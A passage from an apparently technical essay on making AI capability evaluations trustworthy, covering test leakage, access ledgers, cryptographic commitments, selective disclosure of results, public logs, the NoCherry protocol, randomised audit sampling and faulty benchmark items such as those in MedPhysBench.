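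Researchers can leak a test this way without noticing. A survey that Rajore and colleagues cite found that 42% of the papers it reviewed might have exposed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because the researchers used services whose terms let the provider improve its models with user data. The survey counted about 4.7 million exposed items from 263 test sets.

Contracts reduce the risk. NIST (2026) says that its new evaluation programme, AITE, keeps evaluation data out of model training, and participants must accept an agreement. But a developer can break such a promise by accident if a log ends up in the wrong folder, which Trask and colleagues give as a reason to use enclaves even where the developer has promised not to keep logs.

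An evaluator can at least record every use of the items. Ma recommends this after withdrawing a claim that a "test firewall" had separated the test data from the development of the method. Ma had taken a 2,000-row trial set from test data that the project had already scored, then used it for more than one decision. Results from the full test set had also influenced the design. Although the model hadn't trained on the data, Ma had seen the test results, and a researcher can fit a method to such results without training anything.

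The method raised average accuracy by 3.07 points on that test set, compared with 0.65 and 0.97 points on two collections not used to develop it. The earlier exposure may explain some of the gap, but so may differences between the collections. The gain on the last collection was 2.58 points when counting only phrases that referred to a single box.

Ma calls for an access ledger that records who used the data, why, which part they used, whether they could see the answers, and what decisions their use influenced. The ledger should identify files by hash, because filenames can mislead. Ma could reconstruct only part of such a record afterwards, and treats the gaps as missing information rather than as evidence that the data had stayed separate.

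The institute's ledger might include these entries:

| Date | Who and why | Items | Answers visible? | What it influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Two outside experts, to look for errors | 1–1,000 | Yes | A list of disputed items |
| February 3 | An engineer, to try the test software on the developer's older model through its API | 1–50 | No | A longer time limit |
| March 2 | The test team, for the main run | 1–1,000 | No | The published score |

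The February entry shows that the developer received 50 items a month before the test. Suppose the model answered 45 of those correctly in March, and 355 of the other 950. Its score is 40% on the full set but about 37% on the items that hadn't gone through the API, and the institute should publish both figures.

The institute can timestamp the ledger every week, so that nobody can remove the February entry undetected after the results come in. The ledger should also start before the January commitment, because an expert who asked a chatbot to improve the wording of a question may have leaked it before the test set was finished. The ledger will still omit anything that people don't report, including a copy that somebody pasted into a chatbot at home.

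## Several commitments and selective disclosure

The institute could follow every step described so far and still cheat by committing to several test sets and showing the auditors only one.

The same trick works with sealed predictions. A forecaster who wants to keep a prediction secret for now can publish its hash. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *Is there a convenient way to make sealed predictions* called this method simple and effective. Suppose that four yes-or-no questions, with 2^4 = 16 possible combinations of answers, will be settled by the end of June. In January the forecaster writes down all sixteen combinations, then salts, hashes and timestamps each one separately. In July she opens the correct one and deletes the other fifteen. Her hash matches and her timestamp is genuine. This works even with SHA-256, whereas the 2007 election trick needed a broken hash function.

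A timestamp shows that a message existed, but not that it was the only one. Todd gives the example of a colleague who said one thing in a chat and later claims to have said another. Anyone who foresaw the dispute could have timestamped two conflicting chat logs. Todd wrote on the Bitcoin Development Mailing List that schemes that prove uniqueness take much more engineering.

### Choosing among twenty scores

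Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%, and an evaluator who wants it to look safe prepares twenty sets of 100 equally hard items. The evaluator commits to all twenty, runs them all and reports only the lowest score. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points, so the lowest of the twenty is on average about 41%, or about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. If the threshold for extra safeguards is 50%, as in the running example, a model that is exactly at the threshold appears to be about nine points below it.

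A developer that wants to advertise a high score can do the reverse:

| Sets committed and run | Average lowest score | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 47% | 53% |
| 5 | 44% | 56% |
| 20 | 41% | 59% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |

A single honest test of this model would give a score of 41% or less about 4% of the time. With twenty tests, the chance that at least one score is that low is about 60%.

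The same cheat works with 1,000 items instead of 2,000. The institute could make twenty random selections of 100 from its 1,000 items, commit to each selection as a separate set, and run all 1,000 items once. The lowest score would again average about 41%. A log signed by the developer would reveal this, because it would show 1,000 requests for a test of 100 items.

Luck affects the scores less when the sets are larger. With twenty sets of 1,000 items each, the lowest score would average about 47%. But an evaluator can also produce different scores deliberately, by making some sets harder than others or by varying the scoring rules. The institute could make two commitments to the same 1,000 items in January, one with a rule that counts refusals as failures and one with a rule that excludes them. After the test it could choose between the resulting scores of 40% and 50%, and the signed log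 would look the same either way.

Companies have had this kind of choice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that its operators let a few companies test many models privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Because the variants were different models, the best scorer may really have been better than the others, but a score chosen for being the highest is still too high on average. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

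### Remedies and what they assume

| Remedy | How it helps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One named commitment per evaluation | Auditors accept only the commitment under a name they knew in advance | Someone independent refuses a second commitment under that name |
| Registration of the planned analysis | The institute says beforehand how many sets it will run and which score it will report | It has not registered a different plan elsewhere |
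| An accountable identity | Each commitment carries a signature that people already connect with the institute | Auditors reject commitments made with other keys |
| An append-only public log | Anyone can count the institute's commitments | Auditors reject unlogged commitments, and everyone sees the same log |
| A rule that an unopened commitment counts against its maker | Hiding a result no longer helps | Auditors know that the commitment exists and who made it |

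The rule on unopened commitments removes most of the benefit of making twenty. If the evaluator has to open all of them, auditors can average the scores over 2,000 items, which gives a standard error of about one point, better than any single set would give. The evaluator only has to open them to auditors, so dangerous items can stay secret from the public. Auditors can't distinguish an innocent reason for not opening a set, such as a lost salt or a cancelled project, from a hidden result, so they should report the unopened set and decline to endorse the score. An evaluator can avoid some disputes by stating, when it publishes each hash, what the hash is for and when it will open the commitment.

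Designers of prediction services have tried to enforce disclosure with software. *Predic-tweet*, a proposal on the code-sharing site GitHub, would use a notary and an "oracle" to guarantee that a prediction becomes public later. George's *Sealed predictions a solution* describes a working web app in which users can't delete a claim and each claim opens automatically on a preset date. If someone sealed all sixteen combinations from one account, all sixteen would appear in public, but a person who used a separate account for each could still point only to the one that was right.

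### Public logs

Websites have a similar problem with duplicates. A browser recognises a site by its certificate, which a certification authority issues, and an authority could issue a second certificate for the same site to an impostor without telling the owner. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs that make such certificates visible. An authority submits each certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack this timestamp. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, although the logs don't prevent authorities from issuing them.

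Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. For test sets, the institute would submit each commitment with a signed statement of its purpose, and auditors would reject any commitment that wasn't in the log before the test. An institute that prepared twenty sets would need twenty signed entries in the log to keep the option of using every set.

The log keeps its entries in a Merkle tree that only grows. Suppose an auditor saves the root in January and returns a year later. The operator gives her a list of hashes, from which she can compute both the January root and the current one. If the operator had removed or changed an entry that was in the log in January, the calculation would not produce the root she saved. For a log with a million entries, the list contains at most 21 hashes.

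This check fails if the operator shows one version of the log to the auditor and another to everyone else, since each version can be consistent with its own past. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues say that users must treat a log as a trusted third party. Auditors can reduce the risk by comparing the roots they have received.

### NoCherry's name rule

In November 2026, Karamuk and colleagues described a narrower safeguard that doesn't need a public log. They designed it to stop people from redrawing an audit sample until they like the result, but it also works against committing to several test sets. Each commitment can have a name with three parts: the committer's public key K, a stream name X and a sequence number N. The institute might name its commitment with its own key, the stream name "biology test 2026" and the number 1.

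Independent servers register the commitments and sign receipts. An honest server registers only one commitment under each name and rejects any other with a different hash, even after it has deleted the contents of the first.

The auditors choose the name and a list of required servers before the institute commits. They accept a commitment only if every server on the list has signed a receipt for the same hash. Suppose they require three servers, two of which are helping the institute cheat:

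1. The institute registers set A under the agreed name and gets three receipts.
2. It then submits set B under the same name. The two dishonest servers sign receipts for it.
3. The honest server refuses, because it has already registered set A.
4. Set B has only two of the three receipts, so the auditors reject it.

If set B had reached the honest server first, set A would have failed instead. The auditors would accept both sets only if the honest server signed for both, which it won't do. One honest server is therefore enough, however many others are dishonest, and the auditors don't need to know which one it is.

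An earlier draft, NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, had no such rule. It treated a commitment as valid if any one server had recorded it. The servers only reported how many commitments the same key had made in the past hour and month, and never rejected one because the key had made many others.

If receipts are required from every server, a fault at one of them can leave an honest institute without a full set. A dishonest institute could invent such a fault and ask to start again under a new name. The auditors therefore query the servers directly. If any required server holds a commitment that the institute signed under the old name, the institute must complete the audit with that commitment or fail. It can switch to a new name only if every server responds and none lists the old one.

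The auditors have to query the servers before the servers delete the commitments. The earlier draft set a default retention period of one month, so auditors who arrive the following year could be too late. Someone should query the servers in January and save the signed answers.

The rule covers only one exact name. An institute could register twenty sets under twenty sequence numbers or stream names and get valid receipts for all of them. If it didn't have to tell the auditors the name until after the test, it could pick the set with the most convenient score. The servers publish signed lists of the streams and numbers under each key. These lists would reveal the extra sets if they were complete and the auditors read them. But commitments under a new key don't appear on the old key's lists, and anyone can create a new key for free.

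Karamuk and colleagues leave control of identities to whoever runs the scheme. They plan to use it for a video benchmark in which each institution takes part by invitation under one identity. The institute could similarly publish its key before January, and auditors could refuse to accept any other key. A developer could still select among evaluators. If twenty institutes each made one honest commitment and tested the same model, the developer could publicise only the lowest score.

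### Six sealed bets

Making several commitments is not dishonest if the maker lists them all. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) lists all its commitments for a program that tries to identify medical research topics before they grow. Each commitment is a sealed list of twenty topics. A topic counts as a success if yearly publications on it at least triple within three years and reach 100.

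Gracia sealed four bets on September 1, 2026 and two on October 7. Five of them make predictions from the same starting date, June 30, 2025, using different versions of the program. If these five were secret, Gracia could wait for the results in early 2029 and publish only the best list. Instead, the paper gives the hashes of all six bets and says in advance that claims about future performance rest on the fifth and sixth, the only two that use exactly the program Gracia had tested on past data.

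In that earlier work, choosing the best combination of methods after seeing the scores gave 88 successes in 120 places, while the same procedure run blind gave 82. Gracia also shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and each time kept the best result from all the methods tried. A random choice from the program's candidates would average about 27 successes, but the best method on shuffled data reached as many as 47. The final program scored 85, so this kind of luck can't explain its result. The calculation needs a complete list of the methods tried, because leaving out failed ones would underestimate how many successes luck could produce.

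The first four bets also had earlier versions. Some of these versions listed the same topic more than once, so Gracia withdrew and replaced them before showing them to anyone. The old timestamps remain, and later timestamped files record each withdrawal. In October, an audit found that none of the four replacements came from the exact program that had been tested on past data. Gracia kept them and sealed the fifth bet the same day.

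Outsiders still have to take Gracia's word that there are only six bets. The timestamps cover manifests (files that list the hashes), which Gracia shows only to people who sign an agreement, so a seventh bet could exist without any public trace. Gracia also discloses a financial interest in the company that sells the program's lists.

### Honest revisions and version chains

Gracia could replace the faulty lists without gaining an unfair advantage because nobody could yet know which topics would succeed. An evaluator can make the same argument for corrections made before a test, if it recorded them.

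Suppose the experts who review the institute's items in January find 12 wrong reference answers. The institute corrects them and publishes a second version in February, with a timestamped statement that contains:

- the version number and the new root
- the hash of the first version's statement
- the positions of the 12 changed items and the reason for the change
- whether anyone had seen a model's answers to those items

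The hash of the first statement shows that the second version came later, and further versions can extend the chain in the same way. The 988 unchanged items keep their salts, so their commitments stay the same. The institute can prove that it changed only those 12 items, without revealing any of them, by publishing both lists of item commitments. It should announce beforehand which version will count, such as the last one registered before the developer publishes its model's hash on March 1.

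A revision made before the official test can still be dishonest if the evaluator has already tried the items on a model. The institute's access ledger shows such a trial of items 1 to 50 on February 3. If nine of the 12 corrections fell among those 50 items, the auditors should ask why, because on average fewer than one would fall there if the corrections were unrelated to the trial. The institute could answer by producing the experts' list of disputed items, timestamped before February 3.

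Corrections made after the test need more care. Suppose the institute finds 20 faulty items in April, including five that the model had answered correctly. Removing all 20 changes the score from 400 out of 1,000 (40%) to 395 out of 980 (40.3%). The institute should publish both scores and add a third version to the chain. If it instead deleted 200 items that the model had failed, the second version would still commit the institute to their contents, so the auditors could ask to see all 200 and judge whether they were faulty.

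A chain can still have a hidden branch. The institute could prepare two different second versions in February, each containing the hash of the first, and show only the one with the better result after the test. The name rule can prevent this if the version number is also the sequence number, because an honest server would then reject a second "version 2".

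## What a commitment does not say about the quality and relevance of the items

Suppose the institute has registered one commitment, logged every revision and shown the auditors a file that matches the January root. The auditors now know they have the original 1,000 items, but those items could still be worthless.

SHA-256 accepts any string of bytes, so an honest opening passes the check no matter what the file contains. The file could hold 1,000 questions that experts spent a year writing, 1,000 copies of "What is 2 + 2?" or random characters.

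The hiding property guarantees that the published value reveals nothing useful about the quality of the items. In the game that defines hiding, the snooper could submit one excellent test and one file of random characters, and her guess about which one was committed would still be hardly better than a coin toss. A zero-knowledge proof could show, for instance, that the hidden file contains 1,000 different items in the right format, but not whether the items are good.

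Auditors who can read the items still have four questions to answer:

- Are the reference answers right?
- Does the grader mark responses correctly?
- Do the items cover the danger that the evaluator claims to measure?
- Does a higher score mean that the model would give an attacker more help?

A set of trivia questions about bacteria could have perfect answers and a perfect grader, and still say nothing about weapons.

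### Two faults in a committed test

Medical physicists calculate radiation doses for patients and the thickness of the walls around treatment machines. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 AI models on such calculations in October 2026. The subject is harmless, so Nusrat could describe the test's faults in detail. The models do a calculation in half of the 1,200 secret items and check a colleague's in the other half. A program creates the items by filling templates with random numbers that depend on a secret key. Scores on the calculations ranged from 33.3% to 100%.

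Nusrat published a SHA-256 hash that fixes the numbers in all 1,200 items. Separate hashes of the software package fix the grader and the wording of the items.

After running the models, Nusrat compared the hardest shielding items with NCRP Report 151, the American guide they are supposed to follow, and found two problems.

The first concerns walls that have to stop both leakage from the machine and radiation scattered off the patient. A physicist calculates the thickness needed for each. If the two results are close, she takes the larger one and adds a half-value layer, the thickness that halves the radiation. The guide uses the half-value layer for leakage, which penetrates further. Nusrat's items use the half-value layer for whichever radiation needs the thicker wall. In a worked example from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the published thickness is 836 millimetres. Nusrat's rule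 gives 825, a difference of 1.3%, which is just outside the grader's 1% tolerance. Nusrat had adopted the rule while fixing an ambiguity in an earlier version of the question.

The second problem is that the items don't specify the share of the machine's work during which the beam points in a given range of directions. Nusrat's reference answers set it to 1 for scattered radiation, as a formula in the guide does. But the guide's worked examples at a scattering angle of 30 degrees use 1/4, which makes the wall between 4.8% and 27.9% thinner.

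The problems affect few items. Among the 20 hardest shielding calculations, the two versions of the first rule give answers more than 1% apart in 2, and the scattering angle is 30 degrees in 4.

Nusrat's software tests missed the mistake because it was in the specification. In one test, the grader accepted the program's own reference answer for all 15,000 items, and a second program agreed with the first. But an AI coding assistant had written both programs from the same specification, so their agreement showed only that they followed it. Only reading the guide exposed the mistake, and Nusrat has not yet compared the other nine generators' items with their source documents in the same way. No outside physicist has reviewed any of the items, though Nusrat plans a blind review.

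The faulty rule also shows why an evaluator should commit to more than the data. The rule is a sentence in a template, and the hash of the 1,200 items covers only the numbers that go into the templates. If Nusrat had published only that hash, rewriting the rule would have left the hash unchanged. The hash of the package would change, because it also covers the templates.

Nusrat doesn't say when the hashes first became public. The paper is dated November 4, after the October runs, so by itself it proves only that the hashes existed by that date. The models took the test through software on a public hub, whose upload records might show an earlier date for the package. But the hub belongs to Prime Intellect, the company where Nusrat holds a residency and whose systems ran the evaluations, so a timestamp from an unrelated authority would have been stronger evidence. There is no sign that Nusrat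 changed anything, but readers can't confirm from the paper that the items were fixed before the models answered them.

### Correcting items after the results

An evaluator who finds such faults after a test can change the scoring, but this weakens the proof that the results did not influence the test, because the evaluator now knows which changes would help which model. If the evaluator leaves the scoring as it is, the known errors stay in the score.

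Nusrat did both calculations. All the main results use the original scoring, which the paper calls frozen. Nusrat then regraded the existing responses and found 12 answers that the grader had marked wrong but that followed the guide. Accepting them would change six scores:

| Model | Frozen score | Answers that followed the guide | Score if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 1 | 99.8% |
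| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5% | 3 | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5% | 3 | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0% | 3 | 89.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7% | 1 | 85.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5% | 1 | 76.7% |

The regrading would move Gemini 4 Argon ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, but the gap between them is too small to mean much under either scoring. Nusrat's statistical tests distinguish the same 51 of the 66 model pairs either way.

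Errors in the items matter more when the test is used to find out what the best models still get wrong. The grader marked nine answers from the four best models as incorrect. Five contained real mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. The other four followed the guide where the items contradicted it or left the number out. As models approach a perfect score, faults in the test make up a growing share of their apparent failures.

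Publishing both the frozen and the corrected scores is a good general remedy. The frozen score shows what the evaluator promised to measure, and the corrected score is the evaluator's best estimate after finding the faults. If both lead to the same conclusion, nobody has to settle the argument about the faulty items. If the evaluator lists each correction with its reason, readers can judge the corrections.

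The corrected score still involves judgement. Six other answers, five of them from DeepSeek V4 Pro, used the value 1/4 at angles where no example in the guide uses it. Nusrat counted these as errors but acknowledged that a suitable pattern of machine use could justify a value below 1. Also accepting DeepSeek's five answers would raise its score to 90.3%.

Regrading also can't fully repair an unclear question. The evaluator can replace a wrong reference answer and mark the old responses again, but if the question leaves out a number, nobody knows what the model would have answered with it. Nusrat plans to add the missing number in version 1.1, which will require new runs. In the running example, the developer's servers would have received the original items in March, so a repaired item would no longer be new to the developer.

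The way an evaluator searches for errors can also bias the corrected score. Suppose the institute's model had been marked right on 492 items instead of 400, for a score of 49.2%, just below the 50% threshold. Suppose also that 15 of the reference answers are wrong. On nine of those items, the model gave the right answer and lost the point. On three, it gave the same wrong answer as the reference and gained a point. On the remaining three, it gave a different wrong answer.

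If the institute reviews only the items that the model failed, it finds the nine lost points and reports a corrected score of 50.1%, which is above the threshold. If it reviews all 1,000 items, it also finds the three undeserved points, and the corrected score is 49.8%. Reviewers should therefore check items without knowing how the model answered them, as the exclusion procedure in the January commitment requires. The institute should also decide in January which score counts if the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For example, it could require safeguards if either score reaches 50%.

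An evaluator can avoid some of this trouble by looking for faults before committing. Nusrat first ran four models on a separate set of practice items and traced the cause of every failure by the three strongest. Four failures were due to faults in the benchmark, three of them in how the grader read answer formats. Nusrat fixed these before freezing the test. This check used none of the secret items, though it evidently missed some faults.

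### What a grader can miss

MedPhysBench's grader checks only the final number, not whether the model used the right method. Nusrat calculated how often each of 97 possible mistakes would push an answer outside the tolerance. In the hardest beam-calibration items, leaving out either of two small correction factors never did. GPT-6 Luna passed 7 of the 20 hardest calibration items, but four of those answers contained two errors that cancelled out. Answering every such item with the same well-chosen number would pass 29% of them.

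Graders can also reject good work. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, cites OpenAI's finding that the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rejected working programs on many of the tasks that models often failed.

Nusrat also had to decide how to score missing answers. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's misuse filter blocked 15 of 300 routine medical calculations as forbidden "cyber content", and another 11 responses broke off before giving an answer. Nusrat counted all 26 as failures, which gave the model a score of 90.0%. It scored 98.5% on the responses it completed. Both figures are accurate. In a test of dangerous abilities, the lower figure would describe the product with its filter on, and the higher one would be closer to what an attacker could get after defeating the filter. A commitment to one scoring rule stops the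 evaluator from switching scoring rules later, but not from choosing the less relevant one at the start.

### Errors and saturation in other benchmarks

MedPhysBench has few faults compared with some other tests. Nusrat cites a 2025 audit by Ye, Tawfik and colleagues that flagged 27.3% of the test instances in MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations. A flagged instance isn't necessarily wrong, but an error rate that high could easily reverse a safety decision. The hash would still match if 273 of the institute's 1,000 reference answers were wrong. If the model got no credit on those items, its 400 correct answers would all come from the other 727, and its score on those would be 55% instead of 40%.

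*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* recorded known quality problems in 40 of its 60 benchmarks. These included contamination and unstable test procedures as well as wrong answers and ambiguous items, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds of the benchmarks have bad answer keys. The benchmarks with known problems were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9 for the others, so people had more time to find faults in them. A new secret test may have no reported errors simply because few people have read it.

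The study's main subject is saturation, which happens when the best models' scores are so close together that a test can no longer tell them apart. By its measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Private tests were no less likely to be saturated than public ones. The study suggests that developers can improve their models on a familiar type of question without seeing the secret items.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, however, too few to rule out a sizeable difference between private and public ones. All 60 also had public documentation and leaderboard results, unlike a classified hacking test. The finding is a reason to doubt that secrecy keeps a test useful for long, but it isn't strong evidence that secrecy makes no difference. Larger tests were less saturated, as were expert-written tests compared with others of similar age.

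The institute's test set may separate safe models from dangerous ones in January but soon saturate, with every new model scoring above the threshold. The old commitment would still be valid, but the institute would need harder items and a new commitment to measure anything useful.

### From a score to real help

A test can have correct answers and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a weapon requires five difficult steps and the institute has 200 items on each. A model could score 40% by correctly answering 80 items on every step, or by correctly answering all 200 on two steps and none on the others. The second model might be far more useful to someone who already knew how to do the other three steps. If the institute had written no items about one of the steps, the overall score would not show the gap.

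Averages hide this sort of pattern in practice. In MedPhysBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 93.7% overall but failed 19 of 20 items on one type of dose calculation because it left out a correction for distance. To anyone using the model for that calculation, the 19 failures would matter much more than the average.

Even success at one task may not carry over to a closely related one. Nusrat gave six models 20 new problems that needed the same correction, then asked them to check a colleague's work on those problems. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations, but approved 16 of the 20 worksheets that left it out. A score for doing a calculation can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model checks one. Nusrat designed this experiment after seeing the main results and tested only one kind of error, so the numbers don't show how common the problem is.

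The gap may be wider between exam questions and real work. *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that leading models score about 92% on medical exams, while the best model got 44.8% on BRIDGE, a benchmark built from real clinical text such as patient records. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as realism, so realism doesn't explain the whole gap. BRIDGE is also a written test and doesn't measure whether patients do better.

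Researchers need evidence from people as well as models to find out whether a dangerous-capability score predicts real help. They could give volunteers a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills, let half of them use the model, and compare the two groups. Repeating this with several models would show whether those with higher scores helped more. These studies are slow and expensive, and a harmless task may leave out the hardest part of the real one. But without such evidence, the institute's 50% threshold is largely a guess, even though the institute fixed it in advance.

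### What critics gain from a commitment

Publishing hashes can make a weak claim look better supported than it is. *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (Schelpe, 2026) describes a commercial system that stores solved types of problem and reuses the solutions with a small AI model. The system answered all 180 test questions correctly with each of four models. Schelpe published SHA-256 hashes of 41 result files but deliberately left out the method and configuration. People can examine the files if they sign a confidentiality agreement.

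Matching hashes wouldn't show that the 180 questions were a fair test. They all came from nine types of problem for which the system already had a stored solution, and it solved none of them when Schelpe emptied the store. Schelpe acknowledges that the claim covers only problems already solved, and runs a public demonstration. But the title invites a comparison with the leading models, none of which Schelpe ran on the 180 questions.

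A commitment does help critics, because the evaluator can't quietly replace the items they criticise. Suppose an expert reads the institute's set and reports 15 wrong answers. Without a commitment, the institute could correct the file and insist that she had seen an old draft. The commitment ties each complaint to an item at a fixed position under the January root, so anyone with access can check it. The developer can use the same evidence to dispute its score.

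This only works if someone competent can read the items. MedPhysBench makes that easier by publishing the programs that generate its items and 600 practice items. The faulty shielding rule appears word for word in a sample question in the paper, so any physicist could find it without seeing the secret set. An institute testing for weapons knowledge can't publish as much, but it could release its scoring rules and some harmless items in the same format. Otherwise it relies on the few experts it allows to see the set, who can estimate the error rate from a random sample.

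The institute can also preserve the doubts its experts had before the test by putting their review notes in one of the tree's free leaves in January. The notes would include the disputed answers and the reasons for keeping them. If the auditors later find a serious fault, they can check whether the institute already knew about it when it published the score.

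## Opening a random sample to auditors

Reading all 1,000 items takes experts a long time, and each person who reads a dangerous test set could leak it. Because the institute committed to each item separately, it can open 100 randomly drawn items to the auditors and keep the other 900 hidden. If three of the 100 have wrong answers, about 3% of the whole set is probably wrong, though the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%.

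Auditors can't rely on the estimate if the institute picks the items. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong and the institute knows which ones. It could open 100 of the 800 items with correct answers, and every opening would match the January root. An honest institute might also bias the sample by picking the items its experts had checked most carefully.

### An auditor's private draw

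In the audit that Rajore and colleagues designed for TRUCE, the auditor picks the items:

1. The owner of the test set commits to each item and its reference answer.
2. The auditor draws 100 positions at random and sends them to the owner.
3. The owner opens the commitments at those positions.
4. The auditor checks the openings and judges whether each item is good.
5. She declares the set good only if all 100 items pass.

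The owner has to commit before it learns the positions, or it could write 100 good items to order.

If 95% of a large set is good, the chance that 100 random items are all good is about 0.95^100, or 0.006. An auditor who declares a set at least 95% good whenever all 100 pass would therefore wrongly clear a worse set at most about 0.6% of the time. The chance that a set she cleared is less than 95% good can be higher, because it also depends on how common such sets are. For example, it would be 100% if every set she audited were less than 95% good.

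The rule would also reject a decent set with 20 faulty items out of 1,000 about 88% of the time. For most test sets, an estimated error rate would be more useful than a pass-or-fail result.

The bound assumes that the auditor judges every item correctly, which experts often can't do. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items are bad. If the auditor recognises every bad item she sees, the set passes with probability 0.0045. If she recognises only half of them, the probability rises to about 0.07. An auditor who shares the institute's mistaken belief about a subject would miss all the errors caused by that belief, however many items she opened.

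Judging items one at a time also misses faults in the set as a whole. In the earlier example of a weapon that takes five difficult steps, every item could pass even if the institute had written none about one of the steps. An auditor who looked at the sample as a whole would notice, because she would expect about 20 of the 100 items to concern that step. Rajore and colleagues suggest running any check that a program can do, such as finding duplicates or counting the items on each step, under encryption or in a secure enclave. The check could then cover all 1,000 items and show the auditor only the result.

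An auditor who draws the sample privately knows it was random, but other people have to take her word for it. She could have told the institute the positions before it committed, or chosen items she knew were good.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes "sealed" audits of AI systems in use, where the auditor commits to a random selection of future cases before the first one arrives and reveals it afterwards. Nothing distinguishes the audited cases from the others, so the system can't behave better on them. The commitment also prevents the auditor from changing her selection after seeing the outcomes. But it doesn't show that she drew the cases at random or kept the list secret.

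### NoCherry's public draw

In NoCherry, which Karamuk and colleagues designed, a randomness beacon picks the sample. The protocol uses drand, the beacon that several organisations run jointly, in a version that emits a new value every three seconds. Suppose that round 5,000 of the beacon comes at 12:00:00, round 5,001 at 12:00:03 and round 5,002 at 12:00:06. The draw then works like this:

1. The institute computes a salted hash of each of its 1,000 items and puts them in a list. It adds the share of items to open, here 10%, and the number of the current beacon round, 5,000, which the protocol calls the anchor round.
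2. At 12:00:01 it signs the whole list and sends it to several servers run by independent operators. The servers never see the items.
3. Each server checks the signature and records the time on its own clock. It accepts the list only if the value for round 5,002, two rounds after the anchor, is still more than a second away. A list that arrives after 12:00:05 is too late, and the server must reject it rather than use a later round.
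4. At 12:00:06 the beacon publishes the value for round 5,002. Each server combines it with the hash of the signed list to get a seed, and uses the seed to shuffle the items and select exactly 100.
5. Each server signs a receipt with the list, the time of registration, the beacon value and the selected positions.
6. The institute opens the 100 selected items.

The anchor round makes all the servers use the same beacon value. If each server instead used the next value after it received the list, a list that reached one server just before 12:00:03 and another just after would get two different samples. The institute would then have valid receipts for both and could show whichever it preferred.

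An auditor can check everything afterwards, even if the servers have shut down. She verifies the signatures and the beacon value, confirms that the registration came before round 5,002, and repeats the selection. She then checks that the institute opened every selected item and that each one matches its hash.

The main gain over TRUCE's private draw is that other people can check the selection. Anyone with a receipt can work out which 100 positions the institute had to open, even if only the auditors may read the items. The public still has to trust the auditors' judgement of what they read. For dangerous items, the institute should give the salts and item hashes only to the auditors, since anyone else could use them to test guesses about the contents.

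NoCherry still requires some trust. If enough of the beacon's operators colluded, they could predict its values. A dishonest server could also wait for round 5,002, help the institute find a list with a convenient sample, and sign a backdated receipt. Nobody could detect the false time from that receipt alone. Auditors can protect themselves by requiring receipts from several servers, because one honest server would refuse the late list. Karamuk and colleagues suggest adding a timestamp from an outside authority in future.

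Because the draw happens so quickly in the running example, the institute would know in January which 900 items the auditors weren't going to see. It couldn't change those items, but in March it could give the model other questions in their place. The auditors could compare only the 100 opened items with the developer's signed log, and those would match. To prevent this, the institute could announce in January that a particular beacon value due the following year would determine the sample. NoCherry's servers reject future anchor rounds, so this would need a separate rule.

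### How many bad items escape

Let n be the number of items in the set, k the number of bad ones and m the number that the institute opens. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad item is:

`P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)`

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n, and C(n − k, m) is the number of ways that avoid every bad item. The fraction is therefore the chance that all the bad items escape. With 100 of the institute's 1,000 items opened, it comes to:

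| Bad items among the 1,000 | Chance that all escape one draw | Chance if the institute can secretly draw five times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | more than 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

A sample of this size would almost certainly expose an institute that had filled its set with junk, but if only five items were bad, it would probably miss them all. For a 95% chance of catching at least one bad item, the auditors would need to open about 260 items if ten were bad, and 950 if only one was.

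The result here depends on the share of the set that the auditors open. If a set of 10,000 items also had ten bad ones, auditors would need to open 1,000 items to get nearly the same result as in the table. But if they want to know whether 5% of the set is bad, opening 100 items is enough for a set of almost any size.

The last column of the table shows why the institute must not be able to redraw the sample. The selection depends on the hash of the signed list, so reordering the items or changing one salt produces a new sample. The institute could register five versions of its list within the same few seconds and show the auditors only the receipt it liked best. If the list contains ten bad items, each draw catches at least one with a probability of 0.65. The institute fails to hide them only if all five draws catch one, which has a probability of 0.65^5, or about 0.12.

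NoCherry's documentation presents repeated draws as a useful feature for someone who commits to a single file. Each commitment gives the file a 10% chance of selection, so after 22 commitments the chance that the beacon has picked it at least once exceeds 90%. This works if the owner has to honour every draw. An owner who can hide draws can keep one that didn't select the file. The name rule prevents this when the auditors have agreed on one name in advance.

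Even a small chance of detection might deter cheating if the penalty is large. Karamuk and colleagues consider an institute that gains G if one bad item escapes and loses R if the auditors catch it. If it cares only about the average outcome, cheating doesn't pay when:

`R / G ≥ (1 − P) / P`

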